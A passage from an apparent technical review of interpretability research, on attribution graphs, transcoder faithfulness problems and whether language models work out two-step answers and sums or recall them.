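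According to the project page for *Llamascopium*, OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, introduced complete replacement models in February 2026. These models combine Lorsa with transcoders. Graphs built with these models contain attention nodes alongside the usual features. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) explain in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that selecting an attention node brings up the pairs of features that contributed most to its attention. An analyst can therefore follow a path through an attention step and see what directed the attention.

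A third approach is to retrain the model so that its attention is sparse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did this with GPT-2. Accounting for 90% of the attention-related influence on an edge then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads, and the time to compute a graph fell from hours to minutes. The graphs are much simpler, but they explain the retrained model, which may not reach an answer the same way as the original.

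### Open-source tools

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the public release of the method in May 2025. The main software library, circuit-tracer, computes a graph from a prompt, displays it and lets the user change features to test an explanation. Hanna and colleagues tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The documentation of a later version of *circuit-tracer* lists transcoders for these models:

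| Model family | Parameters | Type of transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 2 billion | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 billion | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen-3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | Per-layer |
| Gemma-3 | 270 million to 27 billion | Per-layer |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | Cross-layer |

Most of the larger models have only per-layer transcoders, the type with the lower replacement score in Ameisen and colleagues' example. Long prompts are also a problem because the number of active features grows with prompt length. The library includes at most 7,500 features in a graph by default, but users can change this limit.

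People who don't want to write code can use Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals. Hanna and colleagues describe its support for Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-3 4B, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers complete replacement model graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. All these models have public weights. Outside researchers can't build such a graph for a commercial model like Claude 3.5 Haiku without access to its weights and activations, so they must rely on what its developer publishes.

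## Checking that the graph describes the model and not its stand-in

An attribution graph for the Dallas prompt describes the local replacement model, which is built to match the language model's output but may not take the same steps to reach it. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which the two models' steps match. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives the example of sorting algorithms, which can put a list in the same order by different procedures. On the Dallas prompt, the replacement model could use a stored completion where the language model used a two-step inference, or the reverse.

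### The perturbation test

Mechanisms that produce the same output for a prompt may still respond differently when something inside them changes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore change a feature in the original model and compare the effects with the graph's predictions. Suppose the graph shows features for Dallas exciting features for Texas, which excite features that promote "Austin". The investigator suppresses the Dallas features, keeps attention frozen, and measures how the other features and the answer change.

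The first of these effects is almost certain to match the graph. Suppressing the Dallas features removes what they add directly to the Texas features' input, so the Texas features weaken more or less regardless of what the model's own MLPs do. Ameisen and colleagues say that this effect comes "for free", and observing it alone tests very little. It is more informative to check whether the features that promote "Austin" also weaken and whether the answer changes.

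The analyst also has some freedom in how to run the test. Ameisen and colleagues usually chose the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect, and they often had to push feature activations well below zero to change the output. In one acronym example, reversing the features that promote an "A" in second place barely affected the answer, but a push five times as strong affected it much more. A successful perturbation of this kind is evidence for the rough shape of a path, but much weaker evidence for its strength.

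In broader tests on 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and recorded the change in the features downstream. The Spearman correlation between the graph's influence scores and the measured effects was 0.72. This statistic compares two rankings, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation, so the graph was a good guide to which effects would be large. But the comparison used only the absolute size of each effect, so it didn't test whether features moved in the predicted direction.

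Another test applied the same perturbation to the local replacement model and to the original, then compared the resulting changes at each later layer. One layer on, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, which is the error expected if the two changes are equally large (2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4). The discrepancies compounded over later layers. The sizes of the changes diverged faster than their directions, perhaps because the replacement model's normalisation is frozen. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine scores.

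A graph is therefore most trustworthy about what a feature does in the next layer or so and least trustworthy about long chains, which makes multi-step routes harder to establish.

A perturbation that has no effect is also hard to interpret. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that ablating most cross-layer features one at a time had no effect. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect. The paper attributes this to redundancy, so it makes sense to suppress a whole group of related features before concluding that a path is absent.

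### A memorised answer that the model didn't have

Olah built a case in which the right mechanism is certain. The original network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each one:

y(i) = ReLU(x(i)) + ReLU(−x(i))

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The training inputs were lists of numbers, each either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on them learned the expected two features for each position in the list, one for positive values and one for negative values.

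Olah then made a single input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature, whose contribution to the output is

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. When the input is p, the product p·x is 3, so the feature has an activation of 1 and outputs p, the right answer. When the input is (1, 0, 0, …), the product is only 1 and the feature stays off. The feature detects one input and returns a stored answer for it. The original network has no such mechanism and processes p like any other list.

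The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Without the extra feature, the transcoder needs three active features to handle p, one for each nonzero number, but a feature that memorises p can replace all three. The penalty roughly counts active features, so memorising p lowers it by about two every time p appears. This reduction would hardly matter if p were rare, and there would be none without the penalty. Olah found that the product of repetition and sparsity pressure controlled whether the feature formed.

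The transcoder gives the right output for p, but a small change to the input exposes the difference. Raising the first number by 0.01 raises only the first output in the original network. In the transcoder, the memorisation feature raises all three outputs by 0.01, as if each number depended on the other two. The table of all such responses is called the Jacobian, and Olah's proposed remedy is to add a penalty for getting it wrong:

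penalty = ‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖²

In this example, the transcoder's Jacobian has six entries of 1 where the original's has 0, so the penalty is 6. Calculating full Jacobians for a large model would take an extremely large amount of computation, but comparing their effects on random vectors gives an estimate of the penalty with little computation. In the toy case, this "Jacobian matching" removed the memorisation feature but left some of the ordinary features slightly distorted.

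Matching the Jacobian may not work as well in a language model. A transcoder could learn barely active features with large weights, which would improve the match without improving the explanation. Olah also expects the Jacobian of a real MLP to contain many small entries that come from neurons serving several purposes at once, so a perfect match isn't desirable. The note describes all of its claims as preliminary.

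Later measurements suggest the mismatch in real models is large. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between the Jacobians of a transcoder and the MLP it imitated in Gemma 3 4B. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that closely copy a single neuron. The remaining features reached only about 0.05 on their own, and most of them didn't reappear when the experimenters retrained the transcoder from a different random start. Some of the mismatch may be the harmless kind that Olah describes, but a feature that disappears on retraining is a poor basis for a claim about how the model produced an answer.

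Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the stand-in matches the model's mechanism. In a test with known components, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that a transcoder had a normalised error of 0.01, but the vectors its features wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones. The transcoder still did much better than a sparse autoencoder, which scored 0.465.

### A real step that the transcoder skipped

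A transcoder can also leave out a step that the model does take. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, set the weights of a small network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when its two inputs differ, and each input is 1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

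g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

| a, b, c, d | e + f | g + h | i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (true) |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 (false) |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (false) |

The network must compute the two XORs before it can combine them, so its computation has two steps. Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available at each layer, and it reproduced the output of both layers perfectly. But under enough sparsity pressure, the transcoder never activated a second-layer feature and used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four of these each detected one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and wrote the final result directly.

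A graph built from this transcoder would run straight from the inputs to the answer, even though cutting the connection between the two layers of the original network destroys the answer. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network did find the second step, with second-layer features that read only e, f, g and h.

The cross-layer transcoder learns the shortcut because the usual sparsity penalty rises very little when a feature writes extra output vectors. The penalty depends on the combined length of all the vectors that a feature writes. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the combined length is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, and with the other constants set to 1 the penalty is tanh(2), or 0.96. Four separate features, each writing a vector of length 1 to one layer, would have a total penalty of 4 × tanh(1), or 3.05. Some transcoders have no such penalty and only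 cap the number of active features, so extra vectors from an active feature are not penalized at all.

This saving also makes cross-layer transcoders useful. Several layers sometimes act like one large layer and build up the same feature together, and a single feature is then the right description. But training encourages the transcoder just as much to merge two steps that are really different.

### Signs of the same problem in language models

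Nobody knows a language model's true mechanisms well enough to check a graph against them, so the evidence here is less direct. Lange and colleagues trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small, with the same data and an average of about 12 to 15 active features per layer. The cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer version had similar numbers throughout. Since the setup was otherwise matched, the imbalance probably comes from the cross-layer design and not from GPT-2.

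They also compared graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using public transcoders. In the per-layer graphs, contributions to the top answer came fairly evenly from all layers. In the cross-layer graphs, almost all of them came from the first two. The sample size is uncertain, because the number of prompts is 60 in the text (split equally between memorised passages, hand-written prompts and random sentences) but 45 in the caption to the results. The two transcoders also came from different developers, so this comparison is less controlled than the one in GPT-2. A cross-layer transcoder should also rely more on early layers even when it is working properly, because it is designed to merge features that repeat across layers.

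The MIT software licence shows how much the choice can matter for a single answer. The licence contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with almost complete confidence. In the per-layer graph, this answer came from one group of features that promoted forms of "sell" and another that responded to lists of present-tense verbs and promoted more of them. Lange and colleagues concluded that the model relied mainly on general grammar, with a small memorised correction.

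The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to the verb features. Its "sell" features connected mainly to features in the first two layers, many of which only identified particular tokens. An analyst who saw only this graph would conclude that the model was reciting the passage from memory.

Lange and colleagues then found that the verb features activated on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 controls. Steering against the features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. This is good evidence that the features represent something general that can affect the model's output, but it doesn't show how much they contributed to the model's confidence in "sell" on the real licence. Lange and colleagues accept that the cross-layer graph might be right here, and that the intermediate structure might be an artefact of the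 per-layer transcoder.

### Does a skipped step matter if the outputs agree?

Readers of the work raised several objections. One wanted to see inputs on which the cross-layer stand-in gives the wrong output, since an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new cases. The XOR network offers an easy way to try this, because it also accepts numbers other than 1 and −1. Consider a lookup table made from four features of the form

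ReLU(± (a − b) ± (c − d) − 3)

with one feature for each choice of signs. Their sum matches i on all 16 original inputs. Now set a to 1.5, b to −1.5, and c and d to 1. In the original network, e is 2 and i is 1. In the lookup table, every feature is 0. The transcoder that Lange and colleagues trained has different weights, so it might fail on different inputs, but a table fitted to 16 points has no reason to follow the network beyond them.

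The reply was that the test is worth running but isn't enough to establish faithfulness. Two systems could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and no test of their outputs would tell them apart. The reader was willing to ignore such differences. That seems reasonable for predicting a model's behaviour, but not for identifying how the model produced an answer, which depends on the steps it took.

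Another reader pointed out that a single layer can compute the whole XOR expression, and asked why it matters if the transcoder does so. Lange and colleagues answered that a transcoder is supposed to show how the original network solved the task, and the original used two steps. The same reader thought that the licence example might only show one transcoder missing one feature. Lange and colleagues replied that the training objective encourages this kind of omission, although more case studies would be needed to show how common it is. The toy network is also tiny, and with many more possible inputs, a lookup table might need too many features to be worth learning.

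The most obvious fix is to penalize each layer's output vector separately, so that writing to four layers incurs about the same penalty as using four features. Lange and colleagues proposed this but didn't test it. A reader who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers, so the fix may not be enough.

### Both errors make a general route look shallow

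Olah's transcoder added a memorised pairing that wasn't in the original network, and the XOR transcoder removed an intermediate step. In both cases, the original network used a general mechanism and the transcoder replaced it with a lookup. On the Dallas prompt, errors like these would strengthen the direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" or remove Texas from the graph. A cross-layer graph without Texas is therefore weak evidence for a stored completion. A graph in which Texas has a strong influence is better evidence for the intermediate step, because both errors would tend to make Texas look less important.

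The risk is probably greatest for text that appears many times on the web, such as the MIT licence. A language model is most likely to memorise such text, but the repetition also lets a transcoder form a memorisation feature of its own. If we found a feature that responds only to the licence, we couldn't tell from that whether Gemma or the transcoder had memorised it.

Another test uses a known circuit in a real language model. GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien traced this behaviour to MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, checked whether a cross-layer transcoder would lead to the same account. They built a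 graph for the 1711 sentence, picked out its most influential features, and measured what those features did for every other starting year.

The features matched the known neurons only loosely, though many were relevant and some promoted larger numbers in general. The feature with the most influence on "18" strongly promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even after 1790. Another feature had an effect only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and a third only when it was 11. Goodfire says these narrow features look more like special-case lookups than the neurons do.

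This error is in the same direction as in the toy models, but the way Goodfire selected the features may explain part of it. Goodfire chose them for their influence on a sentence containing 1711, which favours features specific to 11. Other narrow features may cover the other years, and together they could amount to a general rule. Goodfire suggests combining several prompts might give a cleaner circuit. An analyst who had looked only at the 1711 graph could easily have mistaken one piece of a general mechanism for a memorised answer.

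### Checks before calling a route shallow

A good first check is to build a second graph with a different type of transcoder. For the Copenhagen prompt described earlier, Ameisen and colleagues found an average path length of 2.3 with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. If Texas appears only in the per-layer graph, it may be a step that the cross-layer graph skipped. It could also be an artefact, so having more steps isn't enough reason to prefer a graph.

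An analyst can also use the model's own neurons in place of learned features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that a small set of active neurons, with a trained linear correction, reproduced the original model's predictions better than transcoders did. But neurons are worse at picking out very specific patterns. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. If the model does store such phrases, a neuron graph could therefore miss one that a transcoder graph would show.

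Where the graphs disagree, the analyst has to test the suspected step in the original model, for example with the Texas-to-California patch described earlier. If the answer changes as predicted, the model has a usable intermediate step, even if the cross-layer graph has no feature for it. To distinguish a real step from a single feature that persists across layers, Lange and colleagues recommend blocking the later layer from reading the earlier layer's result. The behaviour should survive if the layers only reinforce the same feature, but break if the later layer transforms the result into something new.

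The last check is to try inputs unlike the transcoder's training data, such as a passage that places an invented town in Texas, followed by a question about the capital of the town's state. If the language model outputs "Austin" and the full replacement model doesn't, the lookup in the graph may exist only in the replacement model. One failure wouldn't establish this, because replacement models often get ordinary text wrong too. The analyst would need to compare the failure rates on unfamiliar and familiar prompts of similar difficulty.

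## Whether a two-step factual answer was worked out or recalled

Lindsey and colleagues' graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" has two paths from Dallas to "Austin", one through Texas and one that skips it. On the longer path, features for Dallas excite features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" excite features that promote capital cities in general. The Texas and capital-city features together excite features that promote "Austin". On the shorter path, the Dallas features excite the "Austin" features directly.

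Lindsey and colleagues checked the graph by pushing groups of features below zero in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the capital-city ones, and the model named the capital of another state. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the capital-city features and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they suppressed the capital-city features, the model's answer wasn't a capital. The model therefore seems to determine the state and the kind of answer separately before combining them.

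These tests don't separate the two paths, because both start from Dallas. A better test changes only the middle step. Lindsey and colleagues found the features for California on a matching prompt about Oakland, then activated them on the Dallas prompt while suppressing the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with other places, although the features for some that aren't US states had to be activated more strongly.

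The swap shows that the model's representation of the state can determine the answer, even while the Dallas features still favour "Austin". It doesn't show that the Texas features were necessary for that answer. Suppose the Texas path adds 5 to the lead of "Austin" over "Sacramento" and the direct path adds 2, for a total lead of 7. Replacing Texas with California turns the 5 into −5, so the lead becomes −3 and the model outputs "Sacramento". But removing Texas without adding California leaves a lead of 2, and the answer is still "Austin". To test whether the Texas features were necessary, an investigator would have to set them to zero and add nothing, since pushing them below zero does more than remove them.

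I think Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out "Austin" by way of Texas, while a direct association between Dallas and Austin favoured the same answer. Nobody has shown that the association would have been enough without the Texas step. It may not reflect a memorised sentence, since the two cities appear together in many texts. Cross-layer transcoders also tend to exaggerate direct paths, so the evidence for the Texas path is stronger.

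### Questions with fewer shortcuts

Dallas and Austin appear together so often that the prompt is a poor test of whether a model can take two steps. The same problem can arise when a question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" because it has often seen the actress's name near the country's, without retrieving 1984. In 2024, Sohee Yang and colleagues built a set of questions that avoids this problem.

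Yang's team excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text, as well as questions that a model could answer by guessing a common answer or matching part of a name. They then measured how often a model answered the two-step question correctly when it knew both facts separately. The best models succeeded about 80% of the time when the bridge entity, the unstated middle term, was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year.

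The team also used Patchscopes to look for the bridge entity in the models' activations, and found it more often for the kinds of question that models answered well. Pan and colleagues describe this result more strongly in their survey, saying that genuine reasoning comes with a hidden representation of the bridge entity and that shortcut-prone questions bypass it entirely. But an analyst can't use a pattern across kinds of question to sort individual answers that way, because a model could represent 1984 and still answer from the association with the actress.

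Accuracy on such questions has risen since. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested models in January 2026 on questions like "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The bridge is 86 and the answer is radon. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps. Always guessing the most likely answer would have scored below 5%.

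| Model | Two-step questions | Three-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |

The Gemini figures are less certain because its reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt had to suppress it indirectly. The scores for Gemini and Opus come from prompts with a count from 1 to 300 after the question. Without that filler, Gemini scored 46% on two-step questions and Opus scored 17%. The extra tokens apparently let the model do more computation, so an investigator who examines only the tokens of the question could miss part of how the model reached its answer.

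Smaller models can often recall two facts separately but fail to combine them. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and 20 two-step chains. The models answered nearly all the single-fact questions correctly, but only 11 or 12 of the combined ones. They typically erred by giving the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country, which suggests that they completed the first step but not the second.

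The difficulty can remain even when the prompt supplies the facts. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the prompt gave three people's birth years and three statements, each saying that another person was born in the same year as one of them. Even models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, didn't reliably beat random guessing when they had to give the year directly. A correct two-step answer from a model of this size should therefore raise more suspicion of a shortcut than one from Gemini 3 Pro.

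### Right answers without a readable bridge

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, come closer to classifying individual answers. They gave Llama 3 3B two-step tasks such as finding the opposite of a word and translating it into Spanish. They kept the examples on which the model got both steps and the full question right, then used the logit lens to look for the intermediate result. Their score for each example was

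score = highest value of 1 / (rank of the intermediate result), over all layers

The score is 1 if the intermediate result is the top-ranked token in some layer, and below 0.1 if it never reaches the top ten. Of all the examples, 82% scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the model seemed to behave in one of two ways. The English antonym appeared before the Spanish answer in nearly every antonym example, but nearly all the questions about the birth year of a film's director showed no trace of the director.

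How often the intermediate result was readable correlated only weakly with accuracy across tasks (r² = 0.22). It correlated much more strongly with how the model represented the task. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick used 100 examples to fit a single shift from each input's embedding to the vector for its answer, then tested it on the remaining examples. The better the shift fitted the task, the less often the intermediate result appeared (r² = 0.65).

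This complicates the choice between "worked out" and "recalled", because a shift that fits new examples goes beyond memorised pairs but contains no intermediate step. The model may have learned some two-step relations as if they were single steps.

Another explanation is that the logit lens missed the director. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports such misses in a test of 1,302 facts that Qwen2.5-7B can answer questions about. Where the model states a fact's object, the lens ranked that object in the top ten for 78% of the facts. Where a two-step question refers to the object only indirectly, the figure was at most 0.1% across layers 8 to 26. Khandelwal and Pavlick found similar patterns with a version of Patchscopes and supported them with interventions, so their result doesn't depend on the lens alone. Still, the lens's failure to show an intermediate answer is very weak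 evidence that the model recalled the final one.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* compared activations directly. Models were trained on new facts that contradicted old ones, then asked two-step questions that depended on the new facts. For each question, the experimenters checked whether the activation for the bridge, the intermediate entity that links the two steps, was closer to the new entity or the old one. With three training methods that didn't target the bridge directly, models answered 36–45% of questions correctly when the activation was closer to the new entity in most of the relevant layers, and 14–24% otherwise. The bridge's activation therefore helps predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly, but models still answered more than half of the questions with the right bridge incorrectly.

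### Models trained on invented facts

Nobody can fully search a commercial model's memory for a stored answer. Researchers can avoid the problem by training models on invented facts and leaving the two-step questions they plan to ask out of the training data.

Yao and colleagues did this with 500 fictional people and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". Their small models answered 99.9% of unseen two-step questions correctly. Learning to answer three-step questions took ten times as many training questions as two-step ones, and four-step questions took a hundred times as many, although starting with easier questions cut the hundredfold increase to fivefold. Probes trained on the four-step model could read all the intermediate people and the answer from the last token of the prompt, but little from other positions. The patching results described earlier show that the representations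 of these people affect the answer in successive layers, so both probing and patching indicate that the model looks up the answer step by step.

They also proved a lower bound on the number of layers L that k steps require, assuming that attention doesn't depend on which person the question names:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits of precision, d is the width of the residual stream and H is the number of attention heads per layer. The bound grows with the number of steps but is tiny in practice. With 16-bit numbers and the dimensions of GPT-2 Small (d = 768, H = 12), four steps require at least 0.0000034 layers. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a one-layer shortcut for any question we are likely to ask, and the evidence for layer-by-layer lookup is experimental.

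Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, asked why models that know both facts may still fail to combine them. They trained an eight-layer model on 40,000 invented facts. It saw all of them as single facts, but only 95% of them were eligible to appear inside two-step training questions. The other 5% appeared only on their own. New two-step questions then fell into four groups:

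| First fact | Second fact | Result on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Used in two-step training | Used in two-step training | Perfect after long training |
| Seen only on its own | Used in two-step training | Improves later |
| Used in two-step training | Seen only on its own | Near chance |
| Seen only on its own | Seen only on its own | Near chance |

To explain the successes, Zhang and colleagues replaced the bridge entity's activation at layer 5 with the activation for the same entity taken from a different single fact. If Ben is both Ana's teacher and Carl's uncle, for example, this is like taking the activation for Ben from the fact about Carl and using it in a question about Ana's teacher. Early in training the replacement usually broke the answer, so the model's representation of Ben depended on which fact it came from. The replacement began to work later, at about the same time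 as the model began to answer new questions. Adding random noise instead did damage the answer, which confirms that the model was using this activation.

The failures had a different cause. When the model answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only convert it into output. In a two-step question, the upper layers have to look up the second fact from the bridge entity, which they never learned to do for facts seen only on their own in training. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by making the model run the same layers twice. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact was new to two-step questions, and to 84% when both facts were.

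*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes a similar failure with questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" Models could separately name the friend and give the friend's birthday, but mostly couldn't answer the combined question for people the experimenters had left out of two-step training.

These results affect the choice of contrast input. Replacing Dallas with a little-known Texan town changes the first fact and keeps the second, so a model that took two steps on the original prompt has a good chance of answering correctly. Asking for the state's official bird changes the second fact, so a model could fail that question even if it worked out "Austin" in two steps.

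### A direct route to an answer the model never saw

Success on an unseen question seems to rule out recall. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, and treated success in this setting as definitive evidence of reasoning. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

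Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, give a reason to be more careful. They trained a one-layer model that simply adds up a score from each word in the question:

score of c = W(a, c) + W(r₁, c) + W(r₂, c)

Here a is the subject, r₁ and r₂ are the two relations, c is a possible answer, and each W is a word's contribution to that answer's score. Suppose the training facts are that Ana's teacher is Ben and that Ben's home town is Cork. The model has nowhere to store "Ben" as an intermediate result, yet it learned to answer questions like "What is the home town of Ana's teacher?" without seeing any of them in training.

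The model could do this only when training also included examples that map each bridge entity to itself, such as "Ben" to "Ben". These examples link the scores for "Ben" and "Cork" in the row of W for Ben. Training tends to produce weights that reuse the same patterns, so the row for Ana, which already points to Ben, gains a score for Cork as well. The two relations only raise the scores of towns relative to people, and "Ana" itself selects Cork.

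The method was nearly perfect with one possible first relation, but its accuracy fell as the number rose to nine. This is probably because the row for Ana then has to favour several towns, and a sum can't easily pick the right one for each relation. A standard GPT-2 model's accuracy declined similarly. Lin and colleagues also found that correct two-step answers in fine-tuned mainstream models occurred alongside a direct association between subject and answer.

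If a model answers a question it has not seen before, it therefore cannot have recalled a stored sentence, but it may still have gone directly to the answer without working out the intermediate step. Whether that direct route counts as shallow depends on the range of questions. It is general when all the questions share one first relation, and it becomes shallow as the number of first relations grows.

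### When the answer is readable before the bridge

If a model works out an answer step by step, the bridge entity should become readable before the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this rule in *Layer-Order Inversion* on questions with two to four steps, keeping only those where the model got both the full question and each individual fact right. They used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which each entity became readable. The averages below compare bridge entities at the subject's last token with the final answer at the question's last token.

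| Model | Steps | First bridge | Second bridge | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 2 | 4.35 | – | 8.38 |
| GPT-J 6B | 3 | 3.60 | 5.24 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J 6B | 4 | 5.37 | 3.59 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.61 | – | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.08 | 7.41 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.61 | 5.59 | 4.24 |

In this comparison, the rule holds for two-step questions. For three-step questions, the answer appears before the second bridge entity in both models, and for four-step questions in Llama 3, it appears before even the first. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion and report that it becomes more common in individual questions as the number of steps grows.

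The choice of token position also matters. At the last token of two-step questions, Llama 3's answer became readable at layer 10.11 on average and the bridge entity at layer 11.81. An analyst who examined only that token would see the answer first, even though the bridge entity had been readable several layers earlier at the subject's position.

Patchscopes output from shallow layers is noisy, so a search for the earliest appearance of a name will pick up chance matches. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with filters to remove them and still found the four-step inversion in Llama 3.

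In an account called probabilistic recall-and-extract, the model's shallow layers recall many facts related to the question, with varying strength, and these can include the final answer. Some of this recall builds up from layer to layer at one token, and some comes from the accumulated context at later tokens. Attention in deeper layers then picks out the fact that answers the question. A step-by-step sequence is the most likely pattern of recall, and a shortcut occurs when early recall of the answer is enough by itself to determine the output.

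Researchers tested whether early recall matters by replacing activations in the original run with values from a run in which noise had corrupted the subject. In GPT-J, disrupting shallow layers at the last few tokens lowered the right answer's probability more than disrupting the subject's position did, especially with more steps. In Llama 3, disrupting the last tokens mattered much less than disrupting the subject. So an answer that is readable early may have little influence on the output, at least in Llama 3, the stronger model.

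The order in which "Texas" and "Austin" appear is therefore weak evidence about how the model produced a single answer. An early "Austin" could be a faint association that the model would have overridden, and an early "Texas" could be a fact that it recalled but never used. Recall-and-extract is also consistent with the Dallas swap, because changing which state the model recalls should change which capital the later layers extract.

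### Reaching a verdict on one answer

For a two-step answer like "Austin", an investigator could proceed as follows:

1. Ask the model for each fact separately. If it gets one wrong but still answers the full question correctly, it probably guessed or used a shortcut.
2. Try other subjects that lead to the same bridge entity but rarely appear near the answer, such as small Texan towns. Success shows that a more general route is available.
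3. Look for the bridge entity at the subject's position and at the last token, using more than one readout. Finding it shows where to intervene, and not finding it settles very little.
4. In the original run, replace the bridge entity with another one. Then, as a separate test, remove it and put nothing specific in its place.

| After replacing Texas with California | After only removing Texas | Verdict |
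|---|---|---|
| "Sacramento" | No longer "Austin" | Worked out, since the answer needed the state |
| "Sacramento" | Still "Austin" | Mixed, since the state can decide the answer but wasn't needed |
| "Austin" | Still "Austin" | Probably recalled, if the same replacement works on other prompts |

The Dallas result belongs in one of the first two rows. A mixed result remains ambiguous because the investigator may have missed a second representation of Texas in the model. Later work examines how unique such circuits are, which is relevant to that problem.

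The procedure also can't classify a model that has merged two relations into one, as may happen with Khandelwal and Pavlick's film questions. Such a model has no bridge entity to replace, but it isn't retrieving a stored answer either. Some questions also have fewer steps than they seem to. Greenblatt excluded phrases like "17th US president" because they appear so often with "Andrew Johnson" in training data that they work almost like another name for him. A question about the 17th US president's birthday involves two facts, but the model may need only one lookup to answer it.

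## Whether a sum was computed or looked up

Addition has an advantage over geography as a test case because an investigator can list every related input. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with "95", it could have looked up a stored answer to that sum or used a procedure that also works for other numbers. Ameisen and colleagues built an attribution graph for this prompt and checked what its features do on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

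The graph has one path for the last digit of the sum and another for its rough size. On the first path, features for numbers ending in 6 and for numbers ending in 9 excite a feature for that pair of endings, which excites features for "the sum ends in 5". On the second, features for numbers near 36 and for numbers near 60 excite a feature for "the sum is near 92". Both paths excite features for sums ending in 95, which promote the answer.

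One path estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other determines that it ends in 5. Neither is enough alone, but if "near 92" means 88 to 97, together they give 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. This method doesn't require carrying a 1, although the model's explanation of how it got the answer included that step.

The feature for the pair of endings works like one entry in a lookup table, and there is a mathematical reason for the model to need such entries. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. If each number contributes to the total separately, then

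total(1 + 4) + total(2 + 3) = total(1 + 3) + total(2 + 4)

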